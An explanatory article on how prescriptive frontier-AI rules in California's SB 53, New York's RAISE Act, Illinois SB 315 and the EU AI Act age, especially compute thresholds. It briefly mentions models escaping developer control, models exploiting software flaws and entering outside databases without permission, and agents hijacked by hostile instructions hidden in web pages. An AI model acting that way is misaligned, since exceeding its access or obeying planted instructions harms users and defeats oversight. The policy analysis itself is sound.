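# Which prescriptive requirements for frontier AI stay meaningful as the technology changes

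## Prescriptive rules for frontier AI and how they go out of date

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train such models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) adopted laws aimed at developers, the companies that train these models. The state laws mostly address rare, very large harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is concerned with a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. This could happen, for example, if a model helped someone make a weapon or escaped its developer's control.

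A law on frontier AI stays in force for years, while developers release new models every few months. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma. A government that responds early may entrench policies that do not work, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. They note that in the year after SB 53 passed, hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. How well a rule survives such rapid change depends a good deal on what kind of rule it is.

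### Kinds of rule

A goal-based requirement states the result to be achieved and leaves the method to the developer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. A prescriptive requirement states what the developer must do. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. An official can check that the framework is on the company's website without judging whether the models are safe enough. That makes prescriptive rules easier to enforce, but Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They also treat the difference between the two types as one of degree, and many real requirements fall in between.

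Prescriptive requirements are either process rules or technical specifications. Process rules govern what an organisation reports, publishes and records, and how it treats its staff. For example, SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Technical specifications govern the model or how the developer tests it. Schuett and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a rule requiring developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers like those they rate highly.

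SB 1047, a California bill that passed both chambers in 2024 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The bill named this safeguard but left most of the engineering open. A rule that prescribed a specific switch in a specific place would have been much tighter, but also much more likely to go out of date when companies changed how they run their models.

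The safety framework is hard to classify because it combines a process rule with technical content. The duty to write and publish a framework doesn't depend on how companies build AI, but the document itself covers which capabilities count as dangerous, how the company will assess them, and what safeguards follow. Under SB 53 the developer supplies this content, may revise it later, and faces a civil penalty for not following it. Technical details therefore do bind developers in California, but the developers write them. Singer and colleagues describe this as a bargain in which the state trusts the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management, and public bodies get the means to verify the companies' claims.

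(Some writers use "prescriptive" more narrowly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, prefers mandated transparency as a starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. In the wider sense of the word, a transparency mandate is itself prescriptive, since it tells a company what to publish and when. Whether it keeps up with the technology is then something to find out.)

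### The five parts of a rule

One part of a rule usually goes out of date before the rest, so it helps to examine each part separately. For example, SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version, with a justification for the change, within 30 days.

1. The coverage test decides which developers or models the rule applies to. Here it combines a threshold of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model) with a threshold of annual revenue.
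2. The trigger is the event that starts the duty, in this case a material modification of the framework.
3. The required act is publication on the developer's website.
4. The standard for the content of that act is that the new version must come with a justification. The statute does not describe what an adequate justification looks like.
5. The deadline is 30 days, and the penalty for failing to publish a compliant document runs up to $1 million per violation.

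Of these, only the coverage test depends on how companies currently build AI. If developers learned to reach the same capabilities with far less computation, a company could fall outside the rule without its models becoming any less dangerous. The trigger is a change to a document, and whether that change is "material" is more a legal question than a technical one. Companies will presumably still have websites in 2035, so they should still be able to publish on them. The content standard should last too, but only because it requires so little that new technology is unlikely to affect it. One paragraph of explanation might satisfy it.

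The invented rule about human feedback goes out of date differently, because the act it requires depends on a particular training method. If developers moved to another method, changing the coverage test or the deadline would not fix the rule.

A statute's coverage rule deserves more attention than its length suggests. Every duty that SB 53 places on developers applies only to companies that meet the compute threshold, so if the threshold misses a company that should be covered, even well-drafted duties won't apply to it.

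### How rules age

A rule becomes technically obsolete when it loses reach or usefulness because the technology changed. The simplest form is loss of reach, where the rule no longer applies to the cases it was written for. The California Legislature acknowledged in its SB 53 findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that additional legislation may be needed then. A fixed threshold can also come to cover too much, because as computing gets cheaper, companies well behind the leaders will cross a line the legislature drew to exclude them.

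A rule can also stop serving its purpose while still applying to the developers it was meant for. Suppose a law required every developer to publish its model's score on a named exam in laboratory know-how. In the first year, scores range from 30 to 70 per cent, and readers can tell which models are more worrying. Three years later, every new model scores above 95. Developers still publish their scores accurately and on time, but the scores no longer inform or protect anybody. This is hard to spot from outside because the compliance record looks excellent.

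A rule can also hold developers to a method after a better one has been found. Under the human-feedback rule, a company that discovered a safer way to train its models would have to keep using the old one or pay to run both. Such a rule can do more harm than a hollow rule, which only wastes effort, because it can prevent a developer from adopting a better safeguard.

A rule that was narrow when the legislature adopted it differs from one that has gone out of date. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The new protections against retaliation cover employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents; other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower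 law. Engineers outside that group have lacked the new protections since the law took effect, and models released since then have not changed that.

A rough test of whether a rule has aged is to ask whether it would have missed the troublesome case when it was adopted. If so, the fault probably lies in the drafting or in the political bargain behind the rule. The test can mislead, because a gap can exist from the first day but not matter for years. SB 53 never covered models trained with slightly less computation than its threshold, but this mattered little as long as no such model was dangerous. If dangerous ones arrive, it seems fair to say that the rule has aged, even though the gap was there from the start.

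SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to consider every year whether three of the law's definitions still fit the technology. All three concern which models and developers the law covers, so the review can catch cases where the law no longer covers those it was meant to. The review does not include the definition of a protected employee, and widening that group would mean returning to the legislature and reopening the earlier debate.

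Durability alone does not make a requirement useful. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and the first item on the list of required contents is the address of the developer's website, which will stay relevant but says nothing about catastrophic risk. There are three separate questions to ask about a requirement: whether technical change has weakened it, whether it was narrow to begin with, and whether following it still informs or protects anyone. Moses, for instance, complains that the risk reports developers write about themselves consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. If that is right, it counts heavily against those reports on the third question, but technical change is not the cause, since companies would have an interest in a favourable account of themselves in any case.

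### The laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws to take effect. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act got its final form in March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already launched its portal and announced a dedicated enforcement unit. The third law is Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect in stages, with the requirements for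 audits and safety frameworks starting a year after the rest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Only a small part of the EU AI Act concerns frontier models, under the name "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Schuett and colleagues list developers' main duties as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duty to mitigate systemic risks is close to a pure goal. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail, and developers can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

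| Law | Status in December 2026 | Date in force | Kinds of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force; signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force; final version signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, registration |
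| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in force; signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus a filed disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force; adopted 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | None of its own | Detailed measures for meeting the Act's duties |

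Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, which Tam describes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

Lawyers disagree a little about how alike the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and sees a de facto national standard, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* stresses that New York's law differs markedly from California's, for example by setting a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The similarities matter more for how the laws will age, because if their shared definition of a frontier model stops fitting the technology, it will be out of date in California, New York and Illinois at once. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, repeats California's definition almost word for word, and New York uses the same compute threshold.

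The state laws also tend to regulate process. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. Moses observes that California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. That may change, as the state's recommendations for new legislation, published on 18 November 2026, include safety and security standards (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

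Federal law could also end state rules that technology has not made obsolete. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws cover. One of its two sponsors is revising it to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

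As of December 2026, only the Californian and European duties have any record of use, and part of the Californian record is not public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not begin its yearly anonymised, aggregated summaries until January 2027. The New York and Illinois duties can be judged only by their wording and by what happens to similar wording in California.

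## How to judge in advance whether a rule will age

Legal scholars studied how to judge a rule from its wording long before frontier AI existed. They divided a rule's precision into several qualities, and a rule can keep one while losing another.

### What precision costs

Writing in 1983, Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, compared three ways of telling airline pilots when to stop flying. A rule could bar anyone past their sixtieth birthday. It could bar anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. Or it could contain long tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on. Diver judges each version on three qualities:

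- transparency: the words have a clear meaning that everyone accepts
- accessibility: people can apply the rule to a real case without much effort
- congruence: the rule produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted

The age limit is transparent, but it grounds many pilots who could fly safely. The "unreasonable risk" standard seems closer to the rule's purpose, but people will interpret it differently. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be hard to use. Diver thinks that looking for a fourth version that avoids the trade-off is hopeless.

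Technical change mostly damages congruence. Suppose medicine keeps pilots fit for longer. "Sixtieth birthday" is as clear as ever, and an inspector can still check it in seconds, but the rule now grounds more people who could fly safely. (The real age-60 rule dates from 1959, and its wording was virtually the same in 1982.)

Diver also warns that amending a rule is costly, and that society bears the losses until the rule is amended. Frontier AI developers could release several generations of models in that time. Still, Diver favours very transparent rules for offences that are easy to conceal, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. Failing to report an AI incident seems to be such an offence, since often only the developer will know about the incident.

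Diver expects legislatures to prefer open-ended wording because many people with different values have to agree on it. SB 53 does not specify what counts as an adequate justification for changing a safety framework, and this may be due as much to the difficulty of getting votes as to caution about the technology.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says that a rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone has to decide a case. He separates this timing from the level of detail, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) treats the two as distinct features of a legal command. With a rule, the government pays to find out what the right behaviour is. With a standard, each company has to work it out for itself, which is wasteful if thousands of companies face the same question. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so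 a detailed rule saves less here than it would for restaurants. If the rule's content expires within a year, the government also has to pay again.

### Regulating the plan

SB 53's safety framework doesn't fit neatly into either of Kaplow's categories, because the developer writes the content after the law passes but before acting. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes this type of rule and classifies regulation by the stage of a company's work at which it applies. Technology-based regulation applies when the company acts, and prescribes equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation applies to the result, for example by limiting emissions. Management-based regulation applies to planning, and requires the company to study its hazards, write procedures to control them, and check that the procedures work.

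One of their cases is American meat inspection. Inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, known as "poke and sniff". Production then sped up, and people worried more about microbes, which inspectors could hardly detect that way. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to identify the points in their process where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct any failures. The department let the companies choose their limits and equipment. Inspectors could review the plans and records, and could still take their own samples.

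Coglianese and Lazer argue that technology-based rules suit industries where companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable. Performance-based rules suit problems where the government can measure the result cheaply. The case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds. Frontier AI seems to meet neither condition, since methods change quickly and nobody has a cheap way to measure how much a model increases the risk of catastrophe.

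A flexible duty can still depend on a rigid definition. The American rule on chemical accidents, adopted in 1992, applies to companies that hold more than a specified amount of a listed chemical. They must update their safety procedures as their technology changes, but a company that switches to an equally dangerous unlisted chemical has no duty to plan for it. The compute threshold in SB 53 creates the same kind of problem.

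Management-based rules can also last because they require very little. A Massachusetts law requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but it does not require them to carry out the plans, and the public cannot see them. SB 53 is stronger on both points because developers must publish and follow their frameworks. Even so, Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubted that the results of such strategies would be large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

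### How specific a requirement can be

Schuett and colleagues apply this older literature to frontier AI. They judge each requirement separately, and at three levels: legislation, regulations issued by an agency, and voluntary technical standards. Four questions set a limit on how specific a requirement should be:

1. How well do people understand the risk? If they understand it poorly, a specific rule can easily miss it, or stop working as the risk changes.
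2. Is it clear which behaviour would reduce the risk? If not, it is usually better to state a principle.
3. How important is legal certainty? The more companies need to know in advance what the law allows, the stronger the case for specific wording.
4. How well do the companies' incentives match the aim of the regulation? If they match badly, the government should either prescribe behaviour or watch closely how companies interpret the principle.

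Only the first two of the four questions have much to do with ageing. The need for certainty, or distrust of the companies, can justify a specific rule even if nobody expects it to last. A legislature could therefore answer all four sensibly and still adopt a rule it will soon have to rewrite.

So it matters who writes the details. Schuett and colleagues ask which body has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating and how slow that is, whether the body's incentives are good, and whether a higher body can supervise it. Legislation is usually the slowest to change, but standards bodies can also be slow when many parties have to agree. They draw on work about the difficulty of updating rules for new technologies, including Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007).

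They try out their questions on nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023.

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-scaling policies (what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous) | Rather abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate, and work on thresholds has only begun |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Rather abstract | The science is young and best practices do not exist |
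| Model reporting and information-sharing | Quite specific | The useful categories of information are fairly clear |
| Security controls | In the middle | Much depends on implementation, but national security experts have knowledge that carries over |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Relatively specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Established programmes for software flaws offer norms to copy |
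| Identifiers of AI-generated content | Rather specific | Other fields have standards to adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Relatively abstract | Experts disagree about priorities and methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques will probably change |
| Controls on training data | Quite abstract | People do not yet know the full range of risks from a dataset |

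The practices for which Schuett and colleagues favour more specific requirements mostly have a history outside frontier AI. Companies have run programmes for reporting software flaws for years, and have worked out how to protect the people who report them and when to allow publication. But it is often unclear how to fix flaws in AI models, and publishing them could help attackers. Schuett and colleagues would still expect companies to accept reports of these flaws and respond in good time where they can.

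Requirements for evaluations should stay abstract, even in voluntary standards. The difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do, for example by giving it tools or better instructions. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look weak, and the best approach differs from one model to another. The developer's own staff are therefore in the best position to do it, though they also have a reason to prefer a reassuring result.

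Schuett and colleagues think legislation on capability-scaling policies could be at least as specific as the commitments 16 companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. They describe their framework as a coarse tool and are unsure exactly where many of the practices belong in it.

### The odd verdict on identifiers

The verdict on AI-generated content is harder to accept than the others. An identifier, such as a watermark (a signature embedded in the content itself), lets people detect that a machine produced an image or text. Schuett and colleagues think requirements for identifiers could be rather specific, because developers could adapt existing standards such as those of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on recording where a file came from.

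But they also report that current techniques are somewhat unreliable and that watermarks do not consistently survive tampering. They add that AI agents will need new standards, which should be somewhat abstract because best practices do not exist. They give nearly the same reason for keeping evaluation requirements abstract. On their second question, whether anyone knows which behaviour reduces the risk, identifiers seem to do little better than evaluations.

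The verdict makes more sense if the duty is only to attach a record of origin in a standard format. A law could specify that duty closely, an official could check compliance, and the rule might last for decades. It would help honest publishers show where their pictures came from, but it would do much less against people who want to deceive, because they can often remove the record by taking a screenshot. A duty to make AI content detectable even after tampering would address the deception, but nobody can yet write reliable technical instructions for it. Agreement on a standard format is therefore not evidence that the format stops the harm.

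### What the advice depends on

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with broad principles, ensure that regulators and independent experts closely oversee how developers meet them, and quickly build up the regulators' own expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific as good practice emerges. They base this on seven assumptions, and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if one or more of them is wrong:

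- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can handle legal uncertainty, since they are few and rich.

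Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about developers' incentives supports arguments for both principles and detailed rules. A company that puts profit before safety may interpret a principle in its own favour, but it may equally look for loopholes in a detailed rule.

Abstract requirements work only if regulators can judge what companies do and tell them when it isn't good enough. Schuett and colleagues even suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. A state that copies the flexible wording without the supervision follows only part of their advice. Of the three American states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois will require independent audits.

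Schuett and colleagues take a warning from the history of nuclear power. American regulators at first imposed specific requirements on power plants to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptable. These requirements did not prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and came to seem too burdensome, so from the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues also note an important difference from AI, which is that regulators initially knew more about nuclear technology than industry did because the US military had developed it first.

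The nuclear case is good evidence that detailed rules can be expensive and still fail, but weaker evidence about how rules age. On this account, the rules failed to prevent accidents in the plants they governed, and new reactor technology played no part. This suggests that the regulators had misunderstood the risk from the start.

### A check for technical assumptions

The following check is this reference's own synthesis, and none of the works above proposes it. For each of a rule's five parts, an assessor lists what has to be true about how companies build, run or test AI for that part to do its job. The assessor then checks whether each assumption is still true after four changes that have taken hold since 2024.

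1. **Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time.** Developers now train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and coding, and let them reason at length before answering. What a model can do therefore depends partly on how much computation it uses while it is working. Check any assumption that the amount of training, or a single test score, tells you how capable a model is.
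2. **Autonomous agents.** Models now carry out long tasks with software tools, without a person approving each step. Check any assumption that harm passes through an answer that somebody reads first.
3. **Heavy internal use before release.** Developers put new models to work inside the company before the public can use them. Check any duty that starts at release.
4. **AI doing AI research.** Models now do part of the work of building and testing their successors. Check any assumption that a person did the work, understood it or could report a problem with it.

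The human-feedback rule that Schuett and colleagues give as an example is incomplete. Suppose a legislature had completed it in 2024 by applying it to models above a training-compute threshold and requiring the fine-tuning before release.

| Part of the rule | What it assumes | Change that weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage test: training compute | Models trained with less computation are less dangerous | Reasoning at run time |
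| Trigger: a planned release | A model does little harm before release | Internal use |
| Required act: fine-tuning with human feedback | People's ratings largely determine how the model behaves, and people can judge what they rate | Reinforcement learning on machine-marked problems; agents; AI doing AI research |
| Content standard: none | Nothing | None |
| Deadline: before release | The important risks begin at release | Internal use |

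The required act has held up worst. A developer could obey the rule by collecting human ratings for a week, then train the model for months on coding problems that a computer marks, even if that later training changed how the model behaves. Human ratings are also less reliable when the model is an agent. A rater can read the whole of an answer about chemistry, but may not notice a dangerous shortcut taken by an agent that worked for six hours and changed hundreds of files.

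A developer might want to let other models do the rating. Schuett and colleagues already listed reinforcement learning from AI feedback as a safety technique in 2024. They also cited research suggesting that working directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may be more effective. A careful legislature could therefore have foreseen that the rule might hold developers to an older method.

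The rule also lacks a content standard, a fault that none of the four changes caused. It does not specify what the raters should reward, so a developer could have complied in 2024 by paying people to rate jokes. The four changes do not make human feedback worthless, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests presumably still prevents some harm. But an official who knew only that the developer had complied would know almost nothing about whether the model was safe.

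Replacing the method with a goal would help. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies could set objectives for preventing misuse, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards, usually with a cleverly worded request). Developers could then change their training methods freely. But goals need the check too, because a test of this one might be based on the assumption that the attacker is the person typing. An agent that reads web pages can also encounter hostile instructions hidden in them, so a model could pass the test and still be open to that attack.

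The check relies on hindsight. A rule that survives these four changes may fail at a fifth, and its drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, as Diver warned. The number of broken assumptions is also a poor guide to how bad the damage is. An agency with the power to amend a definition might quickly fix an outdated coverage test, whereas a rule that requires the wrong safeguard may have to be repealed.

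## Who the rules apply to: computing power, revenue and spending

California's SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Companies below that threshold are exempt even from duties unrelated to computing power, such as the ban on punishing whistleblowers.

### The thresholds in the laws

SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies later. Under a second threshold, a developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

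Every covered developer must report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report with each new model. For smaller developers, that report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and tell the state about risks from using their own models internally. Most of the requirements apply only to developers that meet both thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out soon after the law passed. At the time, outside analysts estimated that only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

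The revenue threshold was a political compromise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first proposed $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. According to the committee's later analysis, amendments then raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

New York's original RAISE text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models, whatever their sales. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced this test with California's two thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the scopes identical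 apart from a few extra qualifiers, such as New York's exemption for academic research at accredited universities. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same two thresholds.

The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, and it can be corrected in either direction for individual models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the part of the AI Act that classifies models, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon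 de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the quality or size of the training data. The American laws use the threshold itself to define which models they cover, and they don't allow such corrections.

### How a compute threshold ages

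Suppose that a dangerous capability, such as useful help with designing a pathogen, takes 10^26 operations to train today. The first models to have it will be roughly at California's threshold. But researchers keep reducing the computation needed for the same performance through better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods. If efficiency improves threefold every year, the capability will take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years. If it improves sixfold every year, the capability will take about 4.6 × 10^23.

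| Years from now | Operations needed at a threefold yearly gain | Operations needed at a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years at the slower rate, a developer could build the dangerous model with less than 4 per cent of the computation set as SB 53's threshold, or less than 0.5 per cent at the faster rate. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations would continue to cover the model for a little more than two years at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one.

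The true rate is not well known. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) drew on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, and was written by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, and elsewhere. It estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Sixfold is therefore a fast case, though later work by Epoch AI that pooled many benchmarks gave higher figures than the 2024 study. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the gain appears only in large training runs and that small models improved far more slowly. If so, no single yearly figure fits models of every size. The 2024 study also measured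 how well models predict text, which differs from how well they help someone make a weapon.

A second problem is that training thresholds do not count the computation a model uses after training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and the same model did better on many tasks when it had more time to reason. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26. They also mention a claim by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, that reasoning is akin to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Brown was describing his own company's method in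 a lecture, so his claim is better evidence that reasoning improves efficiency than of how much it does.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, soon did something similar with far less computation than either threshold. It reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, so:

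6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the computing power set as the EU's threshold and about 3 per cent of California's. It then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which it described as comparable to o1 on reasoning tasks.

Newer models do not always use more training compute than the ones they replace. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier, because OpenAI was getting better returns from the later stages of training. If so, ranking the two by training compute would place GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. OpenAI does not publish these figures. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the dip may have been temporary.

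SB 53 partly addresses this problem by counting compute used for reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude from "training compute". Their objection that a threshold would ignore reinforcement learning altogether therefore doesn't apply to California's law. But counting this compute helps only if it brings the total over the threshold. If a little reinforcement learning adds a lot of capability, the total still understates what the model can do.

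Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* notes that SB 53 does not explicitly cover distilled models. The law's definition also does not mention the computation that went into the larger model. Even at a company the law covers, a distilled model could fall outside the requirements for a safety framework and incident reporting, because both are limited to frontier models. The company may still report incidents with the distilled model voluntarily.

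New York's original text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, but its duties applied only to developers that had already spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. It would have covered OpenAI's own small models, but not a model that a new company had spent $6 million distilling from someone else's.

A computing threshold can also come to cover too many models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the most common criticism of SB 1047 was that its threshold would cover far more than frontier models as computation got cheaper. The bill therefore added a minimum training cost of $100 million, to exclude cheaper runs. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years and fall below that minimum. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*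 (2025) says that more models could also cross SB 53's computing threshold over time. SB 53's revenue threshold limits the burden, since a small company that crosses the computing threshold has only the lighter duties.

A fixed threshold can therefore miss a small, dangerous model while covering a large, ordinary one.

How serious this is depends on what the threshold is for. The threshold will get worse each year at finding every dangerous model. But the California Legislature also wrote that it wanted to "track the frontier" and avoid burdening smaller companies behind it. The leading companies also benefit from better algorithms, and most will presumably keep using all the computation they can get. The 10^26 threshold may therefore identify those companies for years, although it will also cover more and more companies behind them.

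### What counts as training

The threshold also assumes that everyone can agree on how much computation went into a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that make this difficult:

- Developers train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. Does the computation that produced the text count?
- Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. Does the developer count the repeated part twice?
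- If a model keeps learning while people use it, does running the model count as training it?
- If a covered model helps to invent a much more efficient design, is a new model with that design covered as well?

Legislators can answer these questions, but their answers may differ. *Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text, counts synthetic data generation toward the total, while the American statutes do not mention it. Two developers could do the same work and report different totals, and a company close to the threshold would have a reason to report the smaller one. The last two questions hardly mattered when legislators first proposed these thresholds, but they will become very important if models do much of the work of building their successors.

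### Export controls on computers

The United States has used limits on computing power in its export controls for decades. In 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer to a military buyer in countries such as Russia and China if the machine could do more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. For civilian buyers the limit was 7,000 million. Ordinary computers soon reached these limits, and in 1999 Apple ran advertisements joking that the government had classified its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon. President Clinton raised the limits several times, and in January 2002 President George W. Bush raised the limit to 190,000 million, 27 times the civilian limit in 1996. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the unit with another measure of performance.

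Even with a higher number, countries could link many unrestricted machines into a powerful one. Partly for this reason, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called the controls ineffective in 2000. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem for AI when they ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model.

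Later controls on AI chips had a different problem, because chipmakers could design around them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that exchanged data more slowly, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. A year after the first restrictions, the department dropped the limit on data exchange and set new limits that the H800 exceeded.

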